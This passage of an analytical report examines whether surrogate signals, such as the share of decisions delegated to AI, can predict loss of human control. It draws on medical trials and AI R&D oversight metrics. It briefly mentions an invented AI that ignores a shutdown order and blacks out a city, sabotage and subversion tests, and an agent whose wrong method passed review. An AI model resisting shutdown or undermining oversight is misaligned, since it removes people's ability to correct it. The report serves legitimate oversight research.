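Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used far more experiments in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*. Their data came from 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, which compared 1,098 versions. They used the first 14 days of a measure to predict its average over 63 days, then checked whether the prediction led to the same conclusion as the full 63 days of data.

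The index and the 63-day results led to the same conclusion about 95% of the time. Of the versions that were significantly better on the index, 79% were also significantly better at 63 days. The index identified 65% of the versions that were significantly better at 63 days, and it would not have led Netflix to launch any that were significantly worse.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, because most versions had no significant effect, and always answering "no effect" would have been right about those. The 63-day average also includes the first 14 days. The index still suits Netflix, which can tolerate missing a third of its improvements. Zhang and colleagues calculate that running about 53% more two-week experiments would make up for the loss. A government can't compensate for rejecting good rules by testing hundreds more.

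*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. The experts thought that long-term effects rarely have the opposite sign to short-term ones. In one exception, Facebook removed some quality controls from how it ranked posts for a random group of users, and those users were more active after a month but less active after two years.

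The group also agreed that an index works well only for experiments of the same kind, and one member gave an example. If activity at 7 days predicts activity at 60 days, and a team starts sending users a notification every 7 days, the 7-day figure rises but no longer predicts 60-day activity as well as it did. The group's firmest conclusion was that nobody can validate an index without running some long-term experiments.

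### When one intervention leads to another

In past data, early interventions often led to later ones. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (Battocchi et al., 2021) gives the example of a firm that invests in its customers. A customer who responds well to one investment is more likely to receive another, which raises sales further. A surrogate index estimated from these data attributes the whole increase to the early response, so it overstates what a new investment would achieve alone.

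An invented example for delegation shows the size of the problem. Suppose that each 10-point fall in unreviewed decisions directly prevents 2 points of failures. Supervisors also like to reward progress, so each 10-point fall makes a firm 30 percentage points more likely to receive a training programme, and training prevents 10 points of failures. The past data then show a reduction of

2 + (0.3 × 10) = 5 points

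for every 10-point fall. If a new rule achieves a 20-point fall and no training follows, the index predicts 10 points fewer failures, but the real figure is 4.

Battocchi and colleagues correct for this by estimating the effect of the later treatments separately and subtracting it from the past outcomes before fitting the index. In the example, this removes the 3 points due to training and leaves the correct 2. The correction requires records of the later treatments and of whatever led people to give them. The index can also understate how much the signal matters if supervisors send trainers to the firms with the worst early readings, because the training makes those firms do better than their readings would otherwise imply.

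*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) notes that the standard surrogate index estimates the lasting effect of a treatment that has ended, such as a training course. A permanent rule keeps acting after the early measurements, so they can't capture its whole effect. The paper's alternative method projects the short-term measures forward one period at a time with the treatment still in place. In two experiments on the social network WeChat, each with over a million users, this method reduced bias by about 60% compared with simpler forecasts.

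### When surrogacy holds only roughly

*A Sensitivity Analysis of the Surrogate Index Approach* (Fan, Manzanares and colleagues, 2026) shows researchers how the estimate changes if treatment and outcome are still associated among units with the same short-term results. The index understates the benefit if treated units do better than their short-term results suggest, and overstates it if they do worse. A researcher who can defend the direction of the remaining association, but not its size, can therefore rule out one side of the range of estimates.

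Fan and colleagues measure the association with Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. In a simulated example with half the units treated, the index gave an effect of 1, but the true effect was negative when tau was below about −0.55. In data from an anti-poverty programme in Pakistan, relaxing the surrogacy assumption often reversed the sign of the estimate.

A simpler formula from Athey and colleagues puts a limit on the index's error in the insurers' case. If, at any given level of delegation, the rule changes the failure rate by at most *c* points in either direction, the index's error is at most 0.91*c*. The regulator can calculate the 0.91 from the six-month data. Since the index predicted a fall of 6.4 points, the rule could be useless or harmful only if *c* were at least 7. The regulator can then ask whether rushed reviews or other side effects could plausibly add 7 points of failures.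 But the calculation still assumes comparability, so it depends on past data that include the outcome.

### A panel of delegation signals

A panel of signals would be better than a single signal if each one covered a different way of losing control. It might combine the share of decisions that AI makes, the share of staff who can still do the work, and the time a firm needs to switch suppliers. Several similar counts of automated decisions would add much less.

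In the insurers' example, the weight of 0.2 came from past cases in which someone had recorded both the signals and whether each insurer kept control. No such cases exist for economy-wide loss of human control. Experts could choose the weights themselves and publish a single score, but the score would reflect their opinion of what matters, which is the kind of judgement Athey and colleagues designed the index to replace.

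Researchers could estimate weights for a smaller outcome, such as whether a firm can reverse its AI's decisions. If they used only experiments, they would need at least as many long-term experiments as signals, and *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) says they would typically need many more. Ordinary business records would be cheaper but less reliable. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, in which observational estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

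Comparability would be especially doubtful because AI systems change quickly. An insurer that let an unreliable system settle half its claims probably kept experienced staff to catch the mistakes, but one that delegates the same share to a much better system may have dismissed those staff. The same level of delegation would then carry a different risk.

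## Measuring delegation in a sector and human control in an economy

Every method described so far needs cases in which someone has recorded both the signal and the outcome. Deaths are easy to record because doctors rarely disagree about whether a patient has died. But researchers have no agreed way to record that people have lost control of an economy, and until they settle on one, they can't find out whether any delegation signal predicts that loss.

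### What counts as losing control

Most writers on the subject use "control" to mean control over AI systems. Somani and colleagues, quoted in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define loss of control as a failure of human oversight to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and possibly catastrophic consequences. Kulveit and colleagues instead define disempowerment as a loss of influence over society. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

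Two invented cases show why the choice of definition matters. In the first, an AI at a power company ignores an order to shut down and blacks out a city for a day before engineers disconnect it. In the second, every AI obeys every order, but ministers and managers no longer know enough to give orders that change anything. Somani and colleagues' definition covers only the first case, and Kulveit and colleagues' covers only the second. Chin and colleagues' definition covers both, because they treat control as relative to who holds it and at what level. In the first case, for example, the power company loses control of its network for a day, but the country keeps control of its energy policy. A validation study would therefore have to specify whose control it measures, and over what.

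Chin and colleagues describe humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset the goals that determine the future. This captures the main worry about gradual disempowerment, that people might be unable to change course even if they wanted to. Such control is very hard to measure because humanity has no central authority and no list of goals. Their example of success is the ozone layer, which is gradually recovering because governments agreed to ban CFCs after scientists found that these chemicals were thinning it. An observer could look for similar cases and check whether treaties and acts of parliament still change what the economy does. But some writers argue that people never had control to lose, and plenty of treaties failed before AI, so a count of failures would mean little without the failure rate from earlier decades.

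Algorithms may also influence the goals people set. Chin and colleagues cite a 2023 field experiment with about 5,000 users of the social network X, in which switching on the algorithmic feed moved users' political attitudes, on average, towards more conservative positions. The change persisted after they went back to a chronological feed. People influenced in this way might set goals and achieve them, and so pass any test of whether their decisions take effect, even though a ranking system had helped shape those goals. Nobody has a good way to distinguish this influence from the ordinary ways people change their minds, so it is probably better to study it separately than to build it into the endpoint.

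Living standards would make a poor endpoint. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative disempowerment*, in which people may stay rich while they lose influence over the economy, from *absolute disempowerment*, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. A study that used poverty as its endpoint would miss the relative stage, when there might still be time to act.

### Four abilities that an inspector could test

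An inspector can't directly observe loss of human control in the narrower sense that defines the true endpoint, but could test the abilities on which control depends. The tests below are hypothetical.

| Ability | A possible test | How the result could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Understand decisions | Staff explain a random sample of the AI's decisions and predict its next ones | They repeat the AI's own explanation |
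| Detect errors | An inspector plants errors and counts how many the staff find | They find only familiar kinds of error |
| Overrule decisions | Staff reverse a batch of decisions while an inspector times them | The AI carries out the reversal for them |
| Run the process without AI | The firm switches its AI off for a week | Staff put off the difficult cases until it returns |

Averaging the four scores would be a mistake, because a firm that could reverse any decision within a minute but never noticed a bad one would score well on average and have very little control. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists four similar conditions for overseeing AI agents, which are systems that plan and carry out tasks with some independence. People need to know about the agent, observe what it does, control its behaviour, and intervene in time when it fails. Intervention depends on the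 other three, since people who can't tell when an agent is failing won't know when to pause it.

An agent can also get an acceptable result by a wrong method. Passi and Singh studied a biology laboratory where an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have averaged the results for each fly and then for the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. By chance, its answer was close enough to pass, and the researchers noticed the error only when they went through its steps. Checking the steps of every task would take a lot of time. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words to answer a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents.

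An inspector also cannot rely on counting the errors that staff catch in normal work, because a low count may mean either that the AI makes few errors or that nobody is looking. Passi and Singh point out that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones, because people become complacent.

Chin and colleagues describe randomised trials by Liu and colleagues in which some participants had an AI assistant and then lost it without warning. They then solved 57% of fraction problems, compared with 73% among people who had never had the assistant. They also gave up on more problems, so part of the gap may reflect effort, and the result doesn't show a permanent loss of skill. It does suggest that an inspector should switch the AI off and watch how people work, because those who perform well with an assistant may perform worse than before once it is gone.

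An economy could fail the four tests even if every firm in it passed them. The payments company Klarna reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and the company sharply slowed its hiring. Service then got worse, especially in unusual cases, and the chief executive promised to rehire. Klarna could rehire because plenty of people still knew how to do the work. If every company had let such staff go years earlier, none of them could have done so. A proper test of an economy would require switching off AI in many firms at once, which few governments would risk. An inspector could at least check how many firms rely on the same supplier. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies had 88% of the market for supplying language models to businesses in late 2025.

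### Who would decide, and when

Firms have an interest in passing these tests, so someone else should judge the results. Medical trials whose outcomes call for judgement often use a committee that doesn't know which patients received the treatment. A panel on human control could similarly judge each firm's test results without knowing its level of delegation. Ideally, the panel would not depend on AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect that reviewing AI decisions in government may itself require more AI. If the panel could not reach a verdict without AI, that would be evidence of a problem.

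The panel would also need a rule for how long a loss of control must last. Stix and colleagues, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, judge loss of control by severity and persistence. Under one hypothetical rule, a sector has lost control if at least half of its firms fail to reverse a batch of decisions in two inspections a year apart, and a serious attempt to restore the ability in between has not worked. Meeting this rule would show only that one attempt to undo the loss failed, not that the loss is permanent. A longer period would give more certainty but delay the verdict, perhaps until it was no longer useful. Researchers would have to fix the rule before they saw any results; otherwise, they could choose whichever version made their signal look best.

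Kulveit and colleagues ask where the tipping points lie beyond which human influence is badly compromised, but nobody knows. Half of all firms is an arbitrary figure, and another panel might reasonably choose a tenth, or count only the firms that the rest depend on.

### Metrics for AI research and software

Delegation in a sector is easier to measure than human control in an economy, particularly in AI research and software, which automated early and keep detailed electronic records. Other sectors may not follow the same path.

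Most of the metrics that Kulveit and colleagues propose measure what AI does. For the economy, they suggest AI's share of GDP, counted separately from labour and capital, and how much AI systems spend without supervision. For culture, they suggest the share of widely consumed content that AI creates, and how common and deep relationships between people and AI become. Their political metrics include AI's role in courts, policy and security. A few metrics concern what people can still do. One is whether traditional democratic mechanisms influence outcomes, and another is the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether anyone can understand it. A public dashboard, *Tracking AI Influence*, also monitors AI's growing influence over the economy, culture and society.

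Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, treat automation and oversight as separate quantities, which makes their work more useful for validation. They propose 14 metrics for companies that develop advanced AI. People have *oversight* of AI research, in their sense, to the extent that they understand the process and exercise informed control over it. The quantity that matters most to them is the *oversight gap*:

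oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved.

A company may also have *oversight capacity*, such as expert staff and monitoring tools, that it doesn't use because of cost or neglect.

Suppose that 1,000 changes a week at a laboratory need careful review, and staff review 900 of them, leaving a gap of 100. The laboratory then hands most of its coding to AI, and 3,000 changes a week need review. Staff with better tools review 2,500, far more than before, but the gap grows to 500. If the AI had instead become so reliable that only 800 changes needed review, the same staff could have reviewed them all. Chan and colleagues expect some effects of AI to narrow the gap and others to widen it. AI systems leave detailed logs and free researchers from routine work, but they also produce more work to check, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

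In the table, "needed", "achieved" and "capacity" all refer to oversight.

| Metric | What a company would record | What it tracks |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores on research tasks | Results on tasks such as replicating a paper | Automation, AI progress |
| Computing efficiency | Yearly fall in the computing needed for a given score | Automation, AI progress |
| Use of computing power | The split between training, experiments, internal AI use and customers | Automation |
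| Capital share | Computing as a share of research spending | Automation |
| AI compared with people | Results for AI alone, people alone and mixed teams | Automation, AI progress, needed |
| Staff views | Researchers' own reports of AI use and time saved | Automation, AI progress, capacity |
| High-stakes decisions | AI's part in decisions such as launching a training run | Automation, achieved, needed |
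| Researchers' time | Hours spent on activities such as reviewing AI output | Automation, achieved |
| Researchers' headcount | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Automation, AI progress, capacity, achieved |
| Permission lists | What AI may do with and without human approval | Automation, needed |
| Sabotage tests | Share of staged sabotage that oversight systems catch | Capacity |
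| Misalignment tests | How readily AI misbehaves in experiments | Needed |
| Defects | Share of AI output with defects, by level of review | Achieved, needed |
| Subversion incidents | Real attempts by AI to undermine research | Needed |

Permission lists come closest to measuring delegation as defined here, because they record which decisions a company has handed over to AI. Chan and colleagues warn that the lists may not match practice, because companies may grant exceptions easily and people may approve actions without much thought. Among the outcome measures, sabotage tests and defect records both give evidence about whether anyone detects errors. None of the 14 metrics directly measures whether a company could still do its research without AI.

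The gap is hard to calculate because the oversight a company needs depends on how reliable its AI is, how much damage a mistake would do, and how much speed people would give up for safety. Chan and colleagues therefore track changes in the need for oversight, not its absolute level. They regard defect records as the most direct measure of the gap. If reviewers work as carefully as before and more defects get through, the need has probably grown.

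Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, because they measure automation that has already happened. The metrics could still work as surrogates, since a surrogate only has to change before the true endpoint does, and automation may well come before loss of control. A more serious problem is that the relationship between the two may not be smooth. Research could be almost entirely automated while people still choose its direction. Automating that last task would barely change the metrics, but it might greatly reduce human control.

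Companies would collect most of the data themselves, and might understate their automation to avoid regulation. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of experts who expected human oversight to decline as AI took on more of the research. Almost all the available evidence comes from what companies choose to release, which is patchy. Toner and colleagues add that better data may not settle disagreement about where automation leads, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works. Researchers who want a signal to persuade sceptics should therefore agree with them beforehand on what result would count against it.

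### How much code AI writes and how much people check

At Google, AI generated 75% of new code in April 2026, up from 50% the previous autumn, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). At Anthropic, its own AI, Claude, had written more than 80% of newly merged code by May 2026. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* puts the share before February 2025 in the low single digits. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's engineers ship about eight times as much code as they did before 2025. In a survey by the software company Sonar, 1,149 people who write code or manage developers estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of their code in 2025. EconoTimes notes that the share for the whole industry has not been measured.

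These figures measure how much code AI writes, but not who decides whether to use that code. Engineers approve the AI-written code in Google's 75%, so in principle people still make the final decision on every line. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, however, describes the company as delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems.

Figures on review are less reassuring when one considers how much the reviewers understand. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe.

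| Statement about AI-written code | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Developers manually review most or all of it before merging | 82% |
| I understand its intent but not every detail | 58% |
| I am very confident that I understand it as thoroughly as human-written code | 26% |
| Reviewers regularly have enough context to judge a change's wider effects | 18% |
| Our AI agents review the code that they wrote | 47% |

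A regulator who tracked only manual review would conclude that people had kept control of most AI-written code, but would be much more worried if they tracked confidence, which the same survey measured. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey and stands to gain if human reviewers seem overwhelmed. The answers are also opinions, and few respondents could check them against results, since only 22% said their organisation tracks defects that reach users.

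AI is also taking on some of the reviewing. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites a figure from GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, that more than one in five reviews there involves an AI agent.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides better evidence than surveys can. It uses records of 300 million work events at 718 firms to compare firms that adopted AI tools at different times. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer, reviewers commented more, and a larger share of changes needed revision, so reviewers had evidently not stopped reading. But this doesn't show whether the oversight gap grew or shrank. Reviewers may be putting in more effort and catching what they should, or the code may have got worse faster than their effort increased. We would need to know how many errors reviewers missed to tell which happened.

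### The same delegation with and without control

Using AI, delegating to it and losing control of it are different things. In an invented example, two firms that process payments start from the same position. Two years later, both write nearly all of their code with AI and let most changes through without human review. Firm A skips review only for minor changes, and its engineers spend the time they save on the payment code and on practising for failures. Firm B uses the savings to dismiss half of its engineers.

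| | Both firms at the start | Firm A after two years | Firm B after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes written with AI | 20% | 90% | 90% |
| Changes that no person reviews | 0% | 60% | 60% |
| Planted errors in payment code that staff find | 80% | 80% | 35% |
| Time to reverse a faulty update | 1 hour | 1 hour | 3 days |
| Urgent repairs that staff complete without AI | 9 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

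AI use and delegation have risen equally in both firms, but only firm B has lost much of its control. Neither the share of AI-written code nor the share of unreviewed changes shows this difference.

Some real firms aim for firm A's arrangement. CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's low-risk changes go out without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and if someone releases risky changes without asking for a review, a person checks that engineer's changes until the record improves. As described, this delegation can be reversed, but this is a vendor's account of its own practice, so it isn't evidence that the practice works.

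*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, makes this a general objection to adoption metrics. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily be disempowered, and many people would welcome the change. A reply to the post gives the example of a piano, which lets a composer write music that would be impossible with the voice alone. Chan and colleagues make a similar comparison with programming languages. Programmers gave up writing machine instructions directly, and can now build far more complex software that still behaves roughly as they intend.

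The objection is strong, and there is evidence that people can use the same tool in very different ways. Chin and colleagues describe a study by Randazzo and colleagues of management consultants who worked with AI. Those who gave it selected tasks and kept the judgement for themselves improved in their own field. Those who worked closely with it throughout learned new skills in using AI. Those who handed over both the analysis and the judgement gained neither kind of skill. A measure of adoption would count all three groups as AI users without distinguishing between them.

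### Telling empowering use from disempowering use

The forum post suggests combining adoption metrics with other evidence, such as interviews with people who use AI in a given sector. Passi and Singh's fieldwork shows why this helps, since usage statistics would not have revealed the single fruit fly. The post also suggests asking people whether they feel disempowered. Self-reports are easy to collect but can mislead in both directions. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's part in important decisions to protect their reputations. Chin and colleagues add that when AI gradually changes what people want, they experience the change as their own preference.

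A more objective approach is to test whether people can predict what the system will do. Such a test needs a fair baseline. If an AI approves 95% of loan applications, someone who always guesses "approved" will be right 95% of the time without understanding anything. One way to correct for this is

score = (accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

Against a 95% baseline, a loan officer who predicts 96% of decisions correctly scores (0.96 − 0.95)/0.05 = 20%. Even a perfect score would not establish control, because people can predict a train timetable without being able to change it. The post acknowledges that the test measures prediction, not control. It also warns that power without understanding isn't enough, as with a remote control for the universe whose buttons are unlabelled.

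The post's most practical suggestion is to plant errors among the AI's decisions and see whether human reviewers object. This can expose reviewers who approve everything without checking. If an inspector plants 60 errors and reviewers catch 45, the catch rate is 75%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 64% to 86%. A firm would need many more planted errors to show a modest improvement. The inspector must also count how often reviewers reject good decisions, because someone who rejected everything would catch every error.

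A second reply to the post argues that planted errors will mostly be the kinds that inspectors expect. They also reveal little about what an organisation does after someone objects, when fear of legal liability may make it respond slowly or not at all. Chin and colleagues describe a case with both rubber-stamping and a failure that planted errors would miss. In May 2026 Starbucks in South Korea advertised a "tank" tumbler on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan that many people took as mockery of the country's democracy movement. An AI tool had reportedly written the slogan. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, and some signed off without opening the attachments. A planted error would probably have exposed those reviewers. But the slogan was reportedly added later and never went through approval, so even careful reviewers would not have seen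 it.

Testing may also change what it measures. Reviewers who know that someone plants errors every week will presumably read more carefully, so firms in a study could appear to have more control than firms outside it. Inspectors could limit this effect by testing rarely and without notice, but they would then collect less data.

### When the signal is part of the outcome

A signal will always correlate with an outcome that includes it. Progression-free survival overlaps slightly with overall survival, because a patient's death counts as an event in both. With delegation, the overlap could be much larger. If researchers used the share of all business decisions made by AI as their signal, and Kulveit and colleagues' metric of major corporate decisions made by AI as their outcome, they would find a strong relationship but learn almost nothing from it.

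The oversight gap shows how large the effect can be. Let *N* be the oversight that a company needs and *A* the oversight it achieves, so that the gap is *N* − *A*. Suppose that *N* and *A* vary independently from company to company, with the same variance σ². If the signal is *A*, its correlation with the gap is

Cov(*A*, *N* − *A*) / √(Var(*A*) × Var(*N* − *A*)) = −σ² / √(σ² × 2σ²) ≈ −0.71.

The signal therefore appears to explain half of the variation in the gap, although it carries no information about how much oversight any company needs. If *A* has twice the standard deviation of *N*, the correlation is −0.89 and the signal appears to explain 80%. The same arithmetic applies to the effects of different rules, so it can inflate the trial-level R² as well. IQWiG would declare a surrogate invalid if the correlation were 0.7 or lower, and a correlation of 0.71, ignoring its sign, is above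 that threshold.

Overlap can also make a useless rule look effective. Suppose researchers define control as the average of five scores out of 100, one of which is the share of decisions that a person signs off. A rule that raises sign-off by 50 points and changes nothing else would raise the control score by 10 points, even if reviewers approved everything unread.

Two measures can share a source of error even when their definitions don't overlap. A gloomy engineer answering a survey may overstate how much the firm delegates and understate how well colleagues understand the code. The two answers would then be correlated across engineers even if delegation had no effect on understanding. A panel that knows which firms delegate most may judge them more harshly, which is another reason to keep that information from the panel.

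Researchers can avoid most of this by defining the outcome without mentioning how many decisions AI makes, and by having it measured later, by different people and with different data than the signal. A regulator could take the signal from permission lists and system logs, and the outcome from tests in which inspectors plant errors, order decisions to be reversed and switch the AI off. Six of Chan and colleagues' metrics, including permission lists and AI's role in high-stakes decisions, are relevant to both automation and oversight. Researchers would have to assign each of these to either the signal or the outcome before looking at the data.

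## Extending a finding from one sector to the whole economy

Suppose researchers took all these precautions and found that delegation in software companies closely tracks loss of human control in those companies. A regulator who wanted to use the software delegation figure as a warning about the whole economy would also need evidence that loss of control in software companies predicts loss of control in other sectors.

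### Two good links can make a bad chain

Imagine that someone could score 50 countries on delegation in software (S), loss of control in software (C) and loss of control in the economy (E). S and C have a correlation of 0.8, and C and E have a correlation of 0.6. Multiplying the two gives 0.48, which seems a sensible guess for S and E. But the true figure could be anywhere from 0 to 0.96. If *a* is the correlation between S and C, and *b* the correlation between C and E, the limits are

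*ab* ± √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) = 0.48 ± √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.48 ± 0.48.

The range is so wide because of what C leaves unexplained. With all three scores on a scale where the variance is 1,

S = 0.8C + 0.6*u* and E = 0.6C + 0.8*v*,

where *u* and *v* are leftovers unrelated to C. The correlation between S and E is then 0.48 plus 0.48 times the correlation between *u* and *v*, so multiplying gives the right answer only if the leftovers are unrelated.

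*u* and *v* could easily be related. In countries that train many engineers, software firms can delegate more than firms elsewhere for the same loss of control, and the same engineers help banks and hospitals keep control of their own systems, so *u* is high and *v* is low. If *u* and *v* were perfectly opposed, the software signal would be useless for predicting the outcome in the whole economy, even if each link looked reasonably strong. A supplier whose products spread through software and other sectors at the same time could instead raise the correlation between the signal and that outcome towards 0.96.

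The chain is reliable only if both links are very strong. The lower limit on the end-to-end correlation is above zero only if *a*² + *b*² exceeds 1. Two correlations of 0.85, the level that IQWiG's scheme requires of a valid surrogate, guarantee an end-to-end correlation of only 0.445, which is well below the 0.7 at which the same scheme rejects a surrogate. The formula holds for any three quantities, so it also applies when each data point is a rule and the three quantities are that rule's effects.

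Cancer research has a chain of this kind, in which drugs for advanced colorectal cancer may shrink tumours, delay the cancer's progression and extend life. *The Validity of Surrogate Endpoints in Sub Groups of Metastatic Colorectal Cancer* (Poad, Khan and colleagues, 2022) used 66 randomised trials to test all three pairs of outcomes. A drug's effect on progression-free survival was a good predictor of its effect on overall survival, but its effect on tumour response was a weak predictor of both. A company whose drug shrank tumours therefore could not use the strong link between progression-free survival and overall survival to argue that the drug extended life. Researchers on delegation can't directly test whether the first step in their chain predicts the last, because no economy has yet had the final outcome.

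### How medical surrogates travel

Poad and colleagues also asked whether the links held for drugs that work in different ways. Progression-free survival was a good surrogate in every drug class with enough trials to judge. How well tumour response worked as a surrogate depended much more on the class. The variance around the line that predicts progression-free survival from tumour response was 0.19 across all the trials, but 0.03 for drugs that block the growth receptor EGFR, given with chemotherapy. Even in that class the line did not pass through zero, so a drug with no effect on tumour response would still have had a predicted effect on progression-free survival. Among patients whose tumours had a mutated KRAS gene, the link was weak, though there were few data.

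Hip bone density has generalised better. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* draws on patient-level data from more than 50 randomised trials and concludes that density can stand in for fractures in trials of varied designs and for drugs with different mechanisms. The FDA has since accepted density as a surrogate. *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD* stresses that this decision is much narrower than it sounds. It covers a specified population and regulatory setting, and it concerns the average difference between treatment groups, so it doesn't establish that a patient whose bones become denser will avoid a fracture.

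Kidney disease offers another success, though a conditional one. The surrogate is the slope of the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), or how fast the kidneys lose their ability to filter blood. *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments* gives a trial-level R² of 0.97 for the slope over three years, with an interval from 0.82 to 1.00. Odler and Fu (2024), in *eGFR slope as a primary endpoint for clinical trials of CKD progression*, note that the underlying 66 trials covered 186,312 people, 17 interventions and four broad groups of disease. The figure is convincing largely because the trials covered such varied interventions and diseases.

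But some drugs change GFR as soon as patients start taking them, and that early change differs from the long-term trend. *Surrogate endpoints in diabetic kidney disease* therefore calls the slope reliable provided that the treatment has no such acute effect. The relationship between slope and risk may also vary with the stage of disease. In a Japanese study of 2,713 patients, *Clinically meaningful eGFR slope as a surrogate endpoint differs across CKD stages*, a 20% lower risk of kidney failure was associated with a decline that was slower by 1.91 units a year in stage 3, but by only 1.12 units in the more advanced stage 4. These are associations among patients, so they don't show what a treatment would achieve. They do suggest that a signal could remain valid in a new sector but need a new scale, because a ten-point fall in delegation could mean something different in banking than in software.

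Doctors can also apply a warning too broadly. After CAST found that flecainide and encainide killed patients, guidelines largely ruled out flecainide for anyone with structural heart disease, a label that covers many different conditions. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* (Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues, 2026) accepts the trial's result but objects to applying it to this whole group. More than three quarters of CAST's patients entered the trial within 30 days of a heart attack. Only about a fifth had an ejection fraction above 50%, and over a third had received no treatment to reopen their arteries. Flecainide slows electrical signals in the heart, which is especially dangerous in muscle that is short of blood. A patient with a long-healed heart attack and good blood flow to the heart may face much less risk.

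The evidence that flecainide is safe for patients with coronary disease is weak. At the Mayo Clinic, 348 patients on flecainide had similar ten-year survival whether or not they had coronary disease. But all of them had taken the drug for at least a year, so the data excluded anyone it killed in the first year. In a larger comparison, patients with obstructed arteries who took flecainide or a related drug did much worse than those on sotalol (hazard ratio 3.80). Karakasis and colleagues rightly call the favourable results hypothesis-generating. Their argument against a blanket ban is stronger than their evidence of safety, and it also applies to delegation. If a signal failed in software, that alone would not show that it would fail in hospitals.

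### How different a new setting can be

Two methods from 2026 are meant to quantify this problem. Hsiao and Parast (2026), in *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience*, estimate the probability that a treatment harms people in a new study that measured only the surrogate. Like Hsiao and colleagues, they run the new study's surrogate values through many altered versions of the relationship between surrogate and outcome seen in earlier data. If the treatment is harmful in 40 of 500 runs, the probability is 8%. They call this the "resilience probability", and a higher value means harm is more likely. The method of Hsiao and colleagues started from a single study, so researchers had to choose the amount of variation themselves. The new method uses several studies to fit two average curves linking surrogate to outcome, one for treated and one for untreated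 people, and to estimate how much these curves vary from study to study.

The estimated probability of harm depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curves. In one simulation the true probability was 7.8%, and the estimates averaged 8.2% with flexible curves and 83.8% with straight lines. Hsiao and Parast also applied the method to real data on schizophrenia drugs, treating each psychiatrist's patients as a separate study. Among one psychiatrist's patients, risperidone did better than haloperidol on the surrogate but worse on the outcome, and the estimated probability of harm was 0.15. Among another's, risperidone did better on both, and the estimate was 0.02. They present this as evidence that the method can tell the two situations apart, but the standard errors were 0.345 and 0.308, so the difference could easily be chance.

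Applying the method to a new sector raises a more basic problem, because the method treats the new study's curves as draws from the same source as the old ones. Twenty studies of software firms would show how much the curve varies among software firms, but not how far a hospital's curve might lie from all of them.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so researchers can't tell from the data whether the patients whose surrogate improved are the ones whose outcome improved. They often fill this gap with a convenient assumption. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) instead consider a range of possibilities and choose the weight on the surrogate that performs best in the worst case. The weight shrinks towards zero if the surrogate would mislead under some of these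 possibilities. Liu and colleagues also adjust for differences between the patients in the old trial and those in the new setting.

Researchers tested the 18-month change in GFR as a surrogate for the two-year change, which should be easy because three quarters of the outcome period has already passed. They estimated the relationship between the two changes from each of three other trials in turn, to see how well the surrogate would work in a trial of 255 people with advanced kidney disease.

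| Trial used to learn the relationship | Patients | Surrogacy score | Predicted treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-protein diet | 584 | 0.282 | 2.34 |
| Dapagliflozin | 4,041 | 0.596 | 1.25 |
| Aliskiren | 8,150 | 0.000 | 0.00 |

The directly measured effect was 1.66. The largest trial gave the worst prediction, so a large study may be less useful than a smaller one in a more suitable setting. But the scores have standard errors of about 0.2 to 0.3, so they may differ less than they appear to. A score of zero means only that the data don't support the surrogate, not that they show it fails. The method also assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics would have responded alike in both trials, which is hard to believe when one trial tested a diet and another a drug.

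The method also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of patient in the new setting must appear in the old one. Suppose that 95% of software firms can check most of their AI's work automatically, but only 20% of firms in the whole economy can. To make a sample of 1,000 software firms resemble the economy, researchers would have to give 80% of the weight to the 50 firms that can't. The sample would then be about as informative as 78 equally weighted firms. If every software firm could check most of its AI's work automatically, reweighting could not make the sample resemble the economy.

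### Reasons to expect the same pattern elsewhere

Banks, hospitals and law firms buy AI from many of the same suppliers as software companies, so a weakness in one model can reach all of them. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) gives a reason to expect this concentration to increase. Its model makes a system improve with use:

performance next period = performance now + ψ × share of tasks,

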